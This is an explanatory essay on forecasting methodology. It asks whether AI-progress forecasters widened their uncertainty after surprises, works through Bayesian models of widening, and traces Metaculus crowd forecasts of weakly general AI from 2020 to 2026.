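# Did AI forecasters widen their uncertainty after being surprised by capability progress?

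## What it means for a forecast to widen, and how to measure it

Most forecasts of AI progress predict either when AI systems will be able to do a certain thing, such as any job that a person can do at a computer, or what score the best system will reach by a set date on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Careful forecasters state either kind as a forecast distribution, which assigns probabilities to all possible dates or scores. Since 2020, AI results have repeatedly fallen far out in the tails of published distributions, usually on the side of faster progress.

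A forecaster who has just missed in this way can move the middle of the next forecast, widen its spread, do both, or do neither. People who plan around forecasts need to know which, because a plan that suits 2035 give or take two years is a poor one for 2035 give or take fifteen.

### One miss and four responses

Suppose AI systems attempt 100 new problems in a yearly contest, and a forecaster predicts the best score. Her median is 40, meaning she thinks the result is equally likely to fall above or below 40. Her interquartile range, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, is 34 to 46 and should contain the result half the time. Her 90% interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, is 25 to 55 and should contain the result nine times in ten. The best system then solves 62 problems, which is a surprise because it is far out in the tail of her earlier forecast. If her distribution is a bell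 curve, she had given a score that high a chance of a little under 1%.

Here is what she might say about next year's contest:

| Response | Median | Interquartile range | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 40 | 34–46 | 25–55 |
| Shift only | 60 | 54–66 | 45–75 |
| Widening only | 40 | 30–50 | 15–65 |
| Shift and widening | 60 | 50–70 | 35–85 |

She could defend any of these rows, even the top one if she thinks this year's problems were unusually easy. Whether she should widen depends on what she thinks caused the miss. She could also stretch only the tails, a case the table omits, say to a 90% interval of 15 to 70, while keeping the interquartile range at 34 to 46. A record of only her quartiles would then show no change.

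A wider forecast is not necessarily better. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) distinguish calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, from sharpness, which is how narrow the forecasts are. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so anyone can measure it on the day of publication, while calibration also depends on what happens afterwards. Gneiting and colleagues recommend the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated, and they use a simulation to illustrate why calibration is not enough. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer draws a number from a bell curve, then draws the outcome from a second bell curve centred on that number. One forecaster knows the number and uses it. Another ignores it and always gives the long-run spread of outcomes. Both are calibrated in the sense that their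 intervals contain the outcome as often as they should, but the second forecaster's intervals are about 40% wider. The opposite fault is overprecision, which means giving intervals too narrow for the forecaster's actual accuracy.

### Who makes these forecasts

Forecasting platforms keep the most continuous record. On Metaculus, a public website, anyone can enter a distribution for a date or a number and revise it until the question closes. The page displays the crowd's median and quartiles. When the site introduced such questions, Metaculus' *Me-calculus* (2016) explained that each user has a fixed amount of probability to spread out and earns more points for putting more of it on the value that comes true, so a narrow distribution makes sense only for someone who is fairly certain. Paid contests put a set list of questions to forecasters and reward accuracy with money. Researcher surveys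 ask large numbers of people who publish in AI for a few dates or probabilities, often with different respondents each time. Expert panels question the same chosen group over several rounds. Personal timelines are dates that individuals publish under their own names, often as a single year and sometimes with a full distribution.

### Dates that move closer

A forecaster might put the 25th percentile for some AI milestone 10 years away and the 75th percentile 40 years away, then halve both after a surprise, to 5 and 20. Her interquartile range drops from 30 years to 15 only because she expects everything twice as soon, so the drop doesn't show that she has become more confident. The time-left ratio corrects for this by dividing the time from now to the 75th percentile by the time from now to the 25th. In this example, the ratio is 4 both before and after the surprise.

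A ratio suits quantities that people misjudge by a multiple. One participant in the discussion under *Metaculus and medians*, a forum post about how Metaculus reports its crowd forecasts, put the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the board) in that class. A reader of *update to samotsvety agi timelines*, a post of forecasts from a group called Samotsvety, suggested that uncertainty about the time left behaves like a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the years left follows a bell curve. If that is right, the time-left ratio equals e^(1.35σ), where σ is the standard deviation of that bell curve. The median does not appear in this formula, so the ratio measures only width. A ratio of 4 corresponds to a σ of about 1.03. Both arguments rest on plausibility, and checking them would require many AI date questions that have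 already resolved. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) reports that Metaculus question developers choose either a linear or a logarithmic scale for the range on which people forecast.

The ratio becomes unstable once the 25th percentile gets close to the present. Suppose a forecaster's 25th and 75th percentiles are 2 and 8 years away, a ratio of 4. If the forecaster leaves both dates unchanged, a year later they are 1 and 7 years away, and the ratio is 7. Six months after that, the ratio is 13, although the interquartile range is still 6 years. So when the 25th percentile is within a couple of years of the present, a rising ratio is good evidence of widening only if the range in years has grown too.

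### Scores near the ceiling

Benchmark scores expressed as percentages can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that these limits should make scores converge, because better hardware and algorithms move even systems with a fixed computing budget towards 100%. Forecasts of those scores converge as well. An interval from 90% to 98% is only 8 points wide, compared with 20 points for one from 40% to 60%, but it spans a larger proportional reduction in errors, four-fifths rather than one-third.

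Log-odds put the two intervals on a fairer footing. Write the score as a fraction p and replace it with ln(p/(1−p)), so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 98% becomes 3.9. The interval from 40% to 60% is then 0.81 wide and the one from 90% to 98% is 1.69. A forecaster who went from one to the other has roughly doubled her width, even though she gave up more than half of it in points. There is some empirical support for the scale: *Two AI Metrics Diverged* discusses two earlier analyses that found an S-shaped relationship between benchmark performance and the logarithm of computing power, and log-odds turn a standard S-curve of this kind into a straight line. (In the contest example, the original interval of 25 to 55 and the shifted one of 45 to 75 are equally wide on either scale, so the labels in the table stand.)

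Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which builds a tool for predicting missing benchmark scores, tries the same transformation and first clips scores to slightly inside those endpoints. Where the analyst clips can matter a good deal. An upper end of 100% becomes 5.3 with a cap of 99.5% and 6.9 with a cap of 99.9%. For a forecast that reaches 100%, the distance from the median down to the 5th percentile is safer to compare.

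### Deadlines that approach

Forecasts for a fixed date get easier as the date approaches. Economists call these fixed-event forecasts, while fixed-horizon forecasts are always made the same distance ahead. Krüger and Plett (2022), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, estimated how uncertainty narrows for German GDP growth. In mid-September, a plausible 80% interval is about ±0.35 percentage points for the current year and ±2 points for the next, more than five times as wide. In their model, the typical error hardly changes while the end of the target year is more than 80 weeks away, falls steeply between about 70 and 20 weeks, and is almost flat over the last 10.

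A forecaster might give a 90% interval for an AI benchmark score in December 2027, once in December 2024 and again in December 2026. If her errors grow with the square root of time, as in a random walk, the interval should shrink by about 42% even if her outlook hasn't changed. If it shrank by only 20%, she would in effect have widened her uncertainty. But the square root is a guess, and the German figures suggest that such rules can be well off. A cleaner, fixed-horizon comparison is between her December 2024 forecast for December 2025 and her December 2025 forecast for December 2026. Both look one year ahead, so the approaching deadline cannot narrow one more than the other.

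Sometimes an analyst can construct the missing forecasts. Ganics, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), in *From Fixed-event to Fixed-horizon Density Forecasts*, used 1981–2020 data from a quarterly US survey in which economists give distributions for the current calendar year and the next. They mixed the two distributions, choosing the weights that would have made the mixture best calibrated on past outcomes. No AI benchmark has close to four decades of forecasts and outcomes, so for AI, analysts usually have to compare forecasts that people actually made the same length of time ahead.

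### Crowds that disagree

The headline figure on a forecasting platform belongs to a crowd, and so does the summary curve from a survey. Its width reflects how unsure each person is and also how far apart people are. When the crowd's distribution is an average of personal distributions, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) splits exactly:

total variance = average personal variance + variance of personal means

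*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) calls these two parts "average uncertainty" and "disagreement". Suppose two forecasters centre on 2030 and 2040, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. The average of their individual variances is 25, the variance of their means is also 25, and the total is 50. A surprise then raises both standard deviations to 7 years and brings their means together at 2034 and 2036. The total is still 50 (49 + 1), even though each forecaster's standard deviation has risen by 40%. If they had instead kept standard deviations of 5 years and moved apart to 2028 and 2042, the total would have risen to 74 without either forecaster becoming less certain.

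This is a practical problem on Metaculus, which keeps each person's latest forecast and gives recent ones more weight. Just after a surprise, the crowd forecast combines people who have updated with people who have not returned to the question, and the gap between the two groups' forecasts adds to its width. The site now also automatically withdraws a forecast if its owner leaves it alone for too long, by default a tenth of the question's lifetime, so the crowd's membership changes as well.

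The width of a survey's forecast depends partly on how the answers are combined. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers, collected three points from each respondent, fitted a curve to them, and took the median of the curves' parameters. This gave a steeper group curve, and so a narrower forecast, than averaging everyone's probabilities for each year, as an earlier survey by Grace and colleagues had done. A reader comparing the two published curves could mistake the effect of the new method for a change in researchers' uncertainty.

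Some statisticians would drop the disagreement part. Knüppel and Krüger, in *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool*, found that if individuals state their own variances correctly on average, adding disagreement makes the pooled variance even more overstated. They were concerned with the accuracy of the pooled forecast. Anyone asking whether people became less sure of themselves has a separate reason to look at the personal part alone, but that requires individual answers, which many AI records do not include. The formula also does not apply to interquartile ranges, the measure those records most often supply, or to date forecasts that put some probability on "never", which have no variance to split.

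### Medians on their own

A survey that asks each person for a single year shows how much people disagree, but not how uncertain each person is. A single estimate can hide a wide range of plausible outcomes. *Metaculus and medians* describes a 2022 question on monkeypox infections where the crowd's median was about 248,000, but the same distribution gave a 10% chance of at least 4.95 million.

Personal timelines have the same weakness. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the medians of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario: 2028 in April 2025, the end of 2029 that August, and December 2030 by January 2026. These medians show that his forecast moved later, but not whether his uncertainty widened. Judging that requires more detail, such as the full distribution from Kokotajlo reproduced in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*,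 a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord. That distribution is for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its median is 2030, and its 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050.

### The test

We check three things after a forecaster is surprised: whether the median moved, whether the interval widened, and whether the next outcome fell inside the new interval. We measure width by the time-left ratio for dates and in log-odds for benchmark scores, comparing forecasts at the same horizon wherever the record allows.

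An outcome inside the interval does not prove that the forecaster widened it, because a large enough shift could also have captured the outcome. A miss is only weak evidence that the forecaster failed to widen, because even a calibrated forecaster misses one in ten 90% intervals and half of all interquartile ranges. Such a forecaster would miss two 90% intervals in a row one time in a hundred if the outcomes were independent, but in AI they seldom are, because one strong new model can raise scores on many benchmarks at once. Krüger and Plett treat growth forecasts similarly, clustering the errors by target year. Four benchmark misses in the same year may therefore be little more evidence than one.

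## When a surprise should widen a forecast

The forecaster in the contest example expected the best AI system to solve 40 of 100 problems, gave a 90% interval of 25 to 55, and then saw a system solve 62. Under probability theory, she may have to widen or narrow next year's interval depending on what she believed beforehand about the sources of error, so a miss of that size is not enough by itself to justify widening it.

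A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to revise her beliefs after a surprising result. She multiplies the probability she gave each possibility before the result by how probable the result was under that possibility, then rescales the products so that they add up to 100%. Statisticians call her beliefs before the result the prior, her beliefs afterwards the posterior, and someone who revises this way a Bayesian.

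### When she knows the noise

Suppose a contest score is the sum of the best system's underlying ability and some luck, depending on which problems come up. Her belief about the ability is a bell curve centred on 40 with variance v₀ = 45. The luck, or noise, also follows a bell curve, and she knows that its variance is s² = 36. The two add up to 81, a standard deviation of 9, which gives her 90% interval of 25 to 55. After she sees a result, the variance of her belief about the ability becomes

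posterior variance = 1/(1/v₀ + 1/s²)

The result does not appear in this formula. Murphy (2007), in *Conjugate Bayesian analysis of the Gaussian distribution*, derives the formula and the rule for the new centre, which averages the old centre and the result, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. The result gets a weight of 45/81, so the result of 62 moves her centre from 40 to about 52. The variance of her belief drops from 45 to 20. Adding the noise back gives a variance of 56, so her 90% interval for the next contest runs from about 40 to 65, which is 25 points wide, down from 30. If the system had solved exactly 40 problems, the interval would have been 28 to 52, which is just as wide. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) makes the same point for bell curves in general.

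She might object that AI systems change from year to year. If she thinks ability also drifts by an uncertain amount, with a variance of 25 a year, she adds this to the 20 and gets 45 again. Her new interval is then 30 points wide, as it was before the miss, so she is right to shift it without changing its width. This would also be true if the system had solved 90 problems.

### When she has to learn the noise

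The weak point in that argument is the assumption that she knows s². After a miss of 22 points she might reasonably suspect that contest scores vary more than she thought. The standard way to allow for this is the normal-inverse-gamma model, which has four parameters. The centre of the forecast is μ, and κ is the number of earlier results that her belief in this centre is worth. Her belief about the noise depends on α, which reflects how much she knows about it, and β, which grows with the squared errors she has seen. After one result x, Murphy gives these updates:

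μ₁ = (κ₀μ₀ + x)/(κ₀ + 1)

κ₁ = κ₀ + 1

α₁ = α₀ + 1/2

β₁ = β₀ + κ₀(x − μ₀)²/(2(κ₀ + 1))

Her forecast for the next result follows a Student t-distribution, which looks like a bell curve with fatter tails. Its width depends on a scale, a cousin of the standard deviation, whose square is

β(κ + 1)/(ακ)

This time the width does depend on the result, through the squared miss in β₁. But κ and α rise after every result, because she learns something from each one, and this narrows the forecast. With κ₀ = 1, α₀ = 2 and β₀ = 2, her scale starts at 1.41. The table gives each miss in units of that starting scale.

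| Distance of the result from the centre | Chance of a result at least that far away | New scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 1.10 |
| 1 unit | 37% | 1.22 |
| 1.6 units | 18% | 1.41 |
| 2 units | 12% | 1.55 |
| 3 units | 4% | 1.97 |
| 4 units | 1.6% | 2.45 |

The switch from narrowing to widening comes at about 1.6 units. So by her own lights she should expect to narrow her forecast after roughly four results in five, and to widen it after the fifth. (The tails also get slightly thinner with each result, so her 90% interval only starts to widen at about 1.9 units.)

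These numbers match the contest if one unit on the model's scale equals 5 points, because her 90% interval is then 25 to 55 again. A score of 62 moves her centre to 51 and widens the interval to about 31 to 71. The interval is now 41 points wide, whereas with known noise the same forecast and the same miss gave an interval 25 points wide with almost the same centre.

How much a surprise should widen her forecast depends most on how well she already knew the noise. If she had started with α₀ = β₀ = 20, her scale would still have been 1.41, but she would have been much surer of it. A result four units away would then have raised the scale only to 1.43, and a result less than 3.8 units away would have lowered it. Someone who forecasts daily temperatures in a city with a century of records knows the noise about that well. Someone forecasting a benchmark that is two or three years old is much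 closer to α₀ = 2, so bad luck is a poor default explanation for a large miss in AI.

### Slow progress or fast progress

Even a forecaster who knows how noisy the scores are may have to widen her forecast after a surprise if she is unsure whether progress is slow or fast. Suppose she expects next year's best score to be about 45 if progress is slow and about 75 if it is fast, with a standard deviation of 5 in either case. If she thinks slow progress is 95% likely, her interquartile range is 42 to 49, because the fast scenario is too unlikely to affect it much.

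During the year, a new system does something that had a 9.5% chance under fast progress and a 0.5% chance under slow progress. She had given this about a 1% chance overall. Because it is 19 times as likely under fast progress, it cancels her 19-to-1 odds in favor of slow progress and leaves her at 50% for each. Her interquartile range widens to 45–75, and the standard deviation of her forecast rises from 8.2 to 15.8 points. Her median is now 60, a score that is unlikely under either scenario.

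Then she receives a second piece of news, just as strong and in the same direction. She had given it a 5% chance, so it is still somewhat surprising. It raises her probability of fast progress to 95%, and because she is now nearly certain of that scenario, her standard deviation falls back to 8.2. The first surprise had widened her forecast because it made fast progress, which she had nearly dismissed, seem plausible again.

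Large misses usually have more than two candidate explanations. *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (2026) considers three: the underlying level has jumped to a new value, the result is ordinary noise, or it is an outlier to ignore. Suppose that after the result of 62, our forecaster gives these explanations probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%. Her best guess for the underlying ability would be 62 after a jump, 52 with ordinary noise and 40 with an outlier, for a weighted average of 51. The variance of her belief about ability rises from 45 before the contest to 119. Of that, 22 comes from uncertainty within each explanation and 97 from the differences between the three best guesses. The 22 is on the low side because the model assumes that one result after a jump reveals the new level exactly, which would be too optimistic for a benchmark score.

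The direction of the surprise also matters. According to a reader's comment in *Does additional data always reduce posterior variance?* (Cook 2026), a small piece of news raises the variance if the surprise is towards the longer tail and lowers it if the surprise is towards the shorter one. Most date forecasts for advanced AI have their long tail on the late side, so news of faster progress should tend to narrow them when measured in years, even for a forecaster who updates correctly. If the logarithm of the time left follows a bell curve, the two tails are equally long on that scale and the effect disappears, which is another reason to prefer the time-left ratio.

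### Widening that comes from the choice of scale

Some textbook examples of widening also disappear when uncertainty is measured on a different scale. Cook considers someone estimating a success rate from a series of trials. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will solve about 10% of a class of hard problems, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. Her belief is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9, which carries as much weight as about ten earlier attempts. If AI solves the next problem, her estimate rises to 18% and her standard deviation to 11 points. If AI fails, they fall to 9% and 8 points. Cook shows that a success always reduces the variance when the prior odds against it are no more than two to one, so only a fairly unexpected success can raise it.

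In log-odds, though, the success in this example cuts her standard deviation from 1.33 to 0.87. She is less sure of the rate in percentage points but has a better idea of its order of magnitude.

Counts of events behave similarly. *Posterior variance* (Cook, 2026) shows that the variance of an estimated rate rises whenever an event occurs and falls between events. A forecaster who expects a major AI breakthrough every two years, based on two in the past four, has a standard deviation of 0.35 breakthroughs a year. Three more in the following year would raise it to 0.45, but they would also double her estimated rate from 0.5 to 1, so her uncertainty relative to the rate would fall from 71% to 45%. The unknown-noise and two-scenario cases are more robust, and are the better guides to whether a forecaster should have widened.

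### Uncertainty falls on average

Since new information can raise uncertainty, it may seem odd that forecasters bother to collect it. The law of total variance resolves this. It is the same formula that splits a crowd's variance into personal uncertainty and disagreement, applied to one person before and after a result:

variance now = average variance after the result + variance of the revised mean

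Neither term on the right can be negative, so on average the variance cannot rise. In the unknown-noise model, for example, the variance of her forecast for next year's score is 4 before this year's contest, on the model's own scale. Averaged over all possible results this year, it will be 3 afterwards, and the remaining 1 is the variance of her revised mean. But about 12% of possible results would raise the variance above 4.

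*Adding more information can make the variance go up* (2011) explains that new data can increase uncertainty under a t-distribution because an extreme value is evidence that the variance is high. A reader of that post adds an example from election forecasting. A poll usually makes the forecast for election day more certain, but a poll showing that opinion is more volatile than the forecaster thought can make it less certain, because opinion could then change more before the vote. In climate science, *Disconcerting learning on climate sensitivity and the uncertain future of uncertainty* (Hannart, Ghil and colleagues, 2013) argues that uncertainty about the climate is prone to increase as researchers learn more.

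### Revisions she can see coming

A Bayesian must also expect her revisions to her mean to average zero. If our forecaster expects next month's news to move her mean date for some AI milestone two years closer on average, she already has reason to move it two years closer today. The rule also applies to probabilities, but medians, which most AI forecasters report, may not follow it exactly when a distribution is lopsided.

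A rational forecaster can be confident about which way she will revise, as Carlsmith (2023) shows in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, and is about to check the result in the newspaper, can be 99% sure that her confidence will rise. It will probably rise by one point, but there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so her expected change is zero.

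Carlsmith, who was then working on AI risk for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is mainly interested in the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI. In one of the essay's examples, a person thinks there is an 80% chance that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". She would put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't, so today she should put it at 42%. She then has an 80% chance of raising her estimate by 8 points and a 20% chance of lowering it by 32. If she says 10% today because the danger doesn't feel real yet, she is making a mistake that she could correct without waiting for GPT-6.

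The rule also limits how far a forecaster can expect to move. She should never give more than a 1-in-x chance that her probability will grow x-fold, so someone at 1% should give herself at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. Within that limit, a run of worrying updates can be reasonable. In an example Carlsmith borrows from Katja Grace, a boat passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill her, so she puts her risk of death at 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. She should therefore be 80% confident that she will see no sign and raise her estimate to 10%.

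Carlsmith's own numbers failed the test. In a 2021 report he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that the relevant kind of AI system would arrive by then at 65%. Those figures implied that he would be about 92% confident of survival if such systems arrived, but on reflection he didn't expect to feel that confident. He soon more than doubled his estimate of the risk, a change he should have considered less likely than not. His advice in such cases is to say "oops" and get the new number right, without biasing it toward the old one. The same advice makes sense for the width of a forecast. Bayes' rule takes the prior as given, so a forecaster who discovers that she never thought much about the tails of her old distribution is better off building a new one than updating it.

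### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Together, the two rules give a test that doesn't require knowing what news a forecaster saw. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) starts with yes-or-no events. If p is the forecaster's probability, her uncertainty is p(1 − p), and her movement is the sum of her squared changes in p. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty over any period. Over one step from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q), which averages to zero because a Bayesian's q equals p on average.

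Their simplest example is the chance of two heads in two coin tosses. It starts at 25%, so uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero, and movement is 1/16. If the first toss is heads, the probability goes to 50% and then to 0% or 100%, and total movement is 5/16. Each happens half the time, so average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

In a single run, total movement and the fall in uncertainty can differ widely. In another example, a politician wins by getting through three weeks without a gaffe, with an even chance of one each week. If there is no gaffe, an observer's probability of a win rises from 12.5% to 25%, 50% and finally 100%. Uncertainty rises for the first two weeks, and total movement is three times the eventual fall in uncertainty, even though the observer has made no mistake.

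Augenblick and Rabin ran the test on 593,218 probability estimates that 3,408 people made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 20%, so the typical human forecaster in this data revised their estimates too much for what they learned. Forecasters were paid for taking part but not for accuracy, which may have encouraged some careless revisions. On the betting exchange Betfair, the excess was about 5%, while an algorithm's live odds for baseball games moved 7% too little.

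The more useful result for AI forecasts applies to quantities such as dates, where the expected squared movement of the mean equals the expected fall in variance. Imagine someone whose mean date for an AI milestone is 2060, with a standard deviation of 10 years. She moves it to 2045 and then to 2035, keeping the standard deviation at 10. Her squared movements total 325 (15² + 10²), but her starting variance was 100, which was the most total movement she could expect before the question resolved. Her variance also hasn't fallen at all. This history suggests her first forecast was too narrow, though it doesn't prove it, since a Bayesian could exceed 325 up to 31% of the time. A starting standard deviation of 20 years would have covered both moves with some variance left over.

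The calculation requires the forecaster's stated width. Augenblick and Rabin prove that without some information about scale, any sequence of means, however erratic, can be likely for some Bayesian. A list of a forecaster's past best guesses therefore can't show on its own that she updated irrationally.

Their yes-or-no test is also poor at detecting a steady drift in one direction. In a simulation where people updated correctly but started at 60% when they should have started at 50%, the test flagged a problem only 6% of the time in samples of 100 histories. A simple check for drift detected the problem 52% of the time.

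### Misses that all go the same way

AI forecasters have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. This suggests a bias, which they would correct by moving the median. Widening the forecast would waste probability on slow outcomes, when the misses have been on the fast side.

A forecaster should use the average of her past misses to decide how far to shift her next forecast, and their scatter around that average to decide how wide to make it. Suppose she has been stating a standard deviation of 9 points, and her last three results came in above her median by 20, 18 and 19 points. She should raise her next forecast by about 19 and has no reason to widen it. If the misses were instead 30, 2 and 25 points, they would still average 19, so she should make the same shift. But their standard deviation around that average is about 15, and estimating the average from only three misses raises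 the standard deviation of her next error to about 17. She therefore needs to widen her forecast, even though every miss was on the same side.

The unknown-noise model follows this logic, but slowly. If our contest forecaster sees a 62 every year, her 90% interval widens from 30 points to 41 after the first one, then narrows to 38, 35, 32 and, after the fifth, just below 30. By then her central estimate is 58. Her interval widens at first because she can't tell whether the level has changed or the year was noisy, and it narrows as similar results accumulate.

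Persistent misses can also mean that each shift was too small. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. A forecaster who underreacts to a big AI advance will be too low again next year, and a larger shift is a better remedy than a wider range. But repeated misses in the same direction aren't always a sign of poor reasoning. A reader of Carlsmith's essay points to work by the economists Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson on interest-rate forecasts that seem to miss this way. The reader says Bayesian updating produces this pattern when something slow-moving and changeable drives the outcome. The forecaster has to learn about the trend as she goes, so the pattern is plain only afterwards.

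If a forecaster misjudged the trend, how much she should widen her forecast depends on how far ahead she is looking. Suppose her standard deviation for a score is 9 points, and she now realises that her estimate of the yearly gain is uncertain by 5 points. One year ahead, that raises her standard deviation to only about 10 points. Three years ahead, the uncertainty from the trend grows to 15 points, which raises her standard deviation to over 17. If she has good reasons to rule out a slowdown, she can put most of the extra width on the side of faster progress.

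A forecaster can't measure scatter from a single miss, such as the one in 2022 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. She can't yet tell whether her forecast was biased or the year was noisy, so she has to rely on how well she understood the noise beforehand. On a new benchmark she usually won't have understood it very well, so she should shift her forecast somewhat and also widen it somewhat.

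## Metaculus dates for general AI, from GPT-3 to 2026

Since 2020, Metaculus has asked forecasters when general AI will arrive, using two questions. Question 3479 covers "weakly general" AI and opened on 18 January 2020, four months before OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model that could handle many tasks without specific training for them. Question 5121 drops the word "weakly" and opened on 23 August 2020. Both were still open in July 2026, with about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters respectively. Nobody can score them yet, but anyone can see how the crowd revised its dates after each surprise.

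### What the two questions require

The Metaculus user Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set four tests for question 3479, and Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces them in full. A single system has to:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
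- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

A typical college-educated person should find all of this easy. The system also has to be unified enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example. Developers can settle the question with a demonstration or a credible statement, and if there is a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts vote. The training data must also include fewer than ten SAT exams. Leading models learn from so much web text that they have probably seen more than that, and labs rarely disclose what the text contains. A system could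 therefore have all four abilities and still leave the question open.

Question 5121 has harder criteria. The tasks need only be ones that "at least some humans" can complete, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site. The Turing test lasts two hours, participants can send images and audio files, and the judges try to expose the machine. The system also has to assemble a model car from instructions and, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, show a high level of expertise in various fields. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises this definition as too strict, because robotics lags behind the rest of AI, and too lenient, because a system could satisfy it without being able to do most remote jobs.

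Commentators use "the Metaculus AGI forecast" to mean either question. The Decoder's headline about human-like AI by 2026 was based on question 3479, while 80,000 Hours uses question 5121. In early 2022 the two medians were about 15 years apart, so a reader who compared an old date from one question with a new date from the other could easily mistake the difference between the questions for a change in the forecast.

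### The record for weakly general AI

In early 2020, the median date for Metaculus question 3479 was about 2050, based on forecasts from only about 20 people. By August, after GPT-3, it was 2032, according to a reader's comment on Leong's (2022) post *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*. The same reader noted that the median had drifted to 2047 by October 2021, and wondered whether forecasters had been disappointed that OpenAI hadn't announced GPT-4.

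Google's language model PaLM and several other strong systems appeared in the spring of 2022, and the drift reversed. The median was down to 2036 by 12 April. A week later, *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) cited the blogger Scott Alexander's report that the median had reached 2033, then added an update to 2029. On 24 March 2023, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) put weakly general AI a little over two years away. The Decoder's undated article probably comes from the spring of 2023, because it mentions GPT-4 and gives the median of about a year earlier as October 2042, which matches the level just before April 2022.

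*Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a blog post, is the only source from before December 2024 that gives quartiles. Most of the later figures come from stored copies of Metaculus' own page, and one comes from a copy in the Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI safety. In the table, "range" means the interquartile range, "ratio" means the time-left ratio, and a dash means missing data. Where only a year is available, the ratio measures time from the middle of that year.

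| Date of forecast | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Range (years) | Ratio | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2020 | – | about 2050 | – | – | – | The Decoder |
| Aug 2020, after GPT-3 | – | 2032 | – | – | – | Leong |
| 8 Feb 2021 | 2029 | 2036 | 2059 | 30 | 4.6 | *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* |
| Oct 2021 | – | 2047 | – | – | – | Leong |
| Early 2022 | – | Oct 2042 | – | – | – | The Decoder |
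| 12 Apr 2022, after PaLM | – | 2036 | – | – | – | Leong |
| About 19 Apr 2022 | – | 2029 | – | – | – | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| 24 Mar 2023, after GPT-4 | – | mid-2025 | – | – | – | Leong |
| Spring 2023 | – | Jan 2026 | – | – | – | The Decoder |
| 21 Dec 2024, just after o3 | Sep 2025 | Dec 2026 | Oct 2029 | 4.1 | 6.7 | Metaculus |
| 18 Jul 2025 | Dec 2025 | May 2027 | May 2030 | 4.4 | 10.8 | Metaculus |
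| 31 Aug 2025 | Jan 2026 | Apr 2027 | Jun 2030 | 4.4 | 13.3 | Metaculus |
| Late 2025 | – | Oct 2027 | – | – | – | Anthony |
| 20 Mar 2026 | – | Apr 2028 | – | – | – | Longterm Wiki |
| Jul 2026 | Sep 2026 | Sep 2027 | Nov 2029 | 3.1 | about 20 | Metaculus |

Between February 2021 and December 2024, the range shrank from 30 years to 4 and the median went from 15 years away to 2, so the range was about twice the time to the median on both dates. In effect, the crowd scaled its whole forecast down by a factor of seven or eight. Its probability that general AI would arrive by 2029 rose from about 25% to about 75%. A Bayesian who starts at 25% has at most a one-in-three chance of later reaching 75%, so the revision was large but not absurd.

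A rough version of Augenblick and Rabin's movement test also gives no sign that the 2021 forecast was too narrow. After February 2021 the median rose by 11 years, fell by about 21 and later rose by about 3. The squares of these moves add up to a little under 600, which is less than the variance of the 2021 forecast. That forecast had a 10% chance of a wait of more than a century, which by itself gives a variance of around 1,000 or more. The test calls for means, but this version uses medians.

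The time-left ratio rises from 4.6 to about 20, but it is close to useless as a measure of widening in the rows with quartiles since December 2024, because the 25th percentile in each is less than nine months away. (The last reading dates from 26 July 2026 at the latest, and moving it back to 1 June would cut its ratio to 11.) Dividing the time to the 75th percentile by the time to the median is safer, and gives 2.5 in February 2021, 2.4 in December 2024, 2.9 in August 2025 and 3.0 in July 2026. If the crowd had kept its December 2024 dates, the passage of time alone would have raised this second ratio to 3.2 by the end of August 2025.

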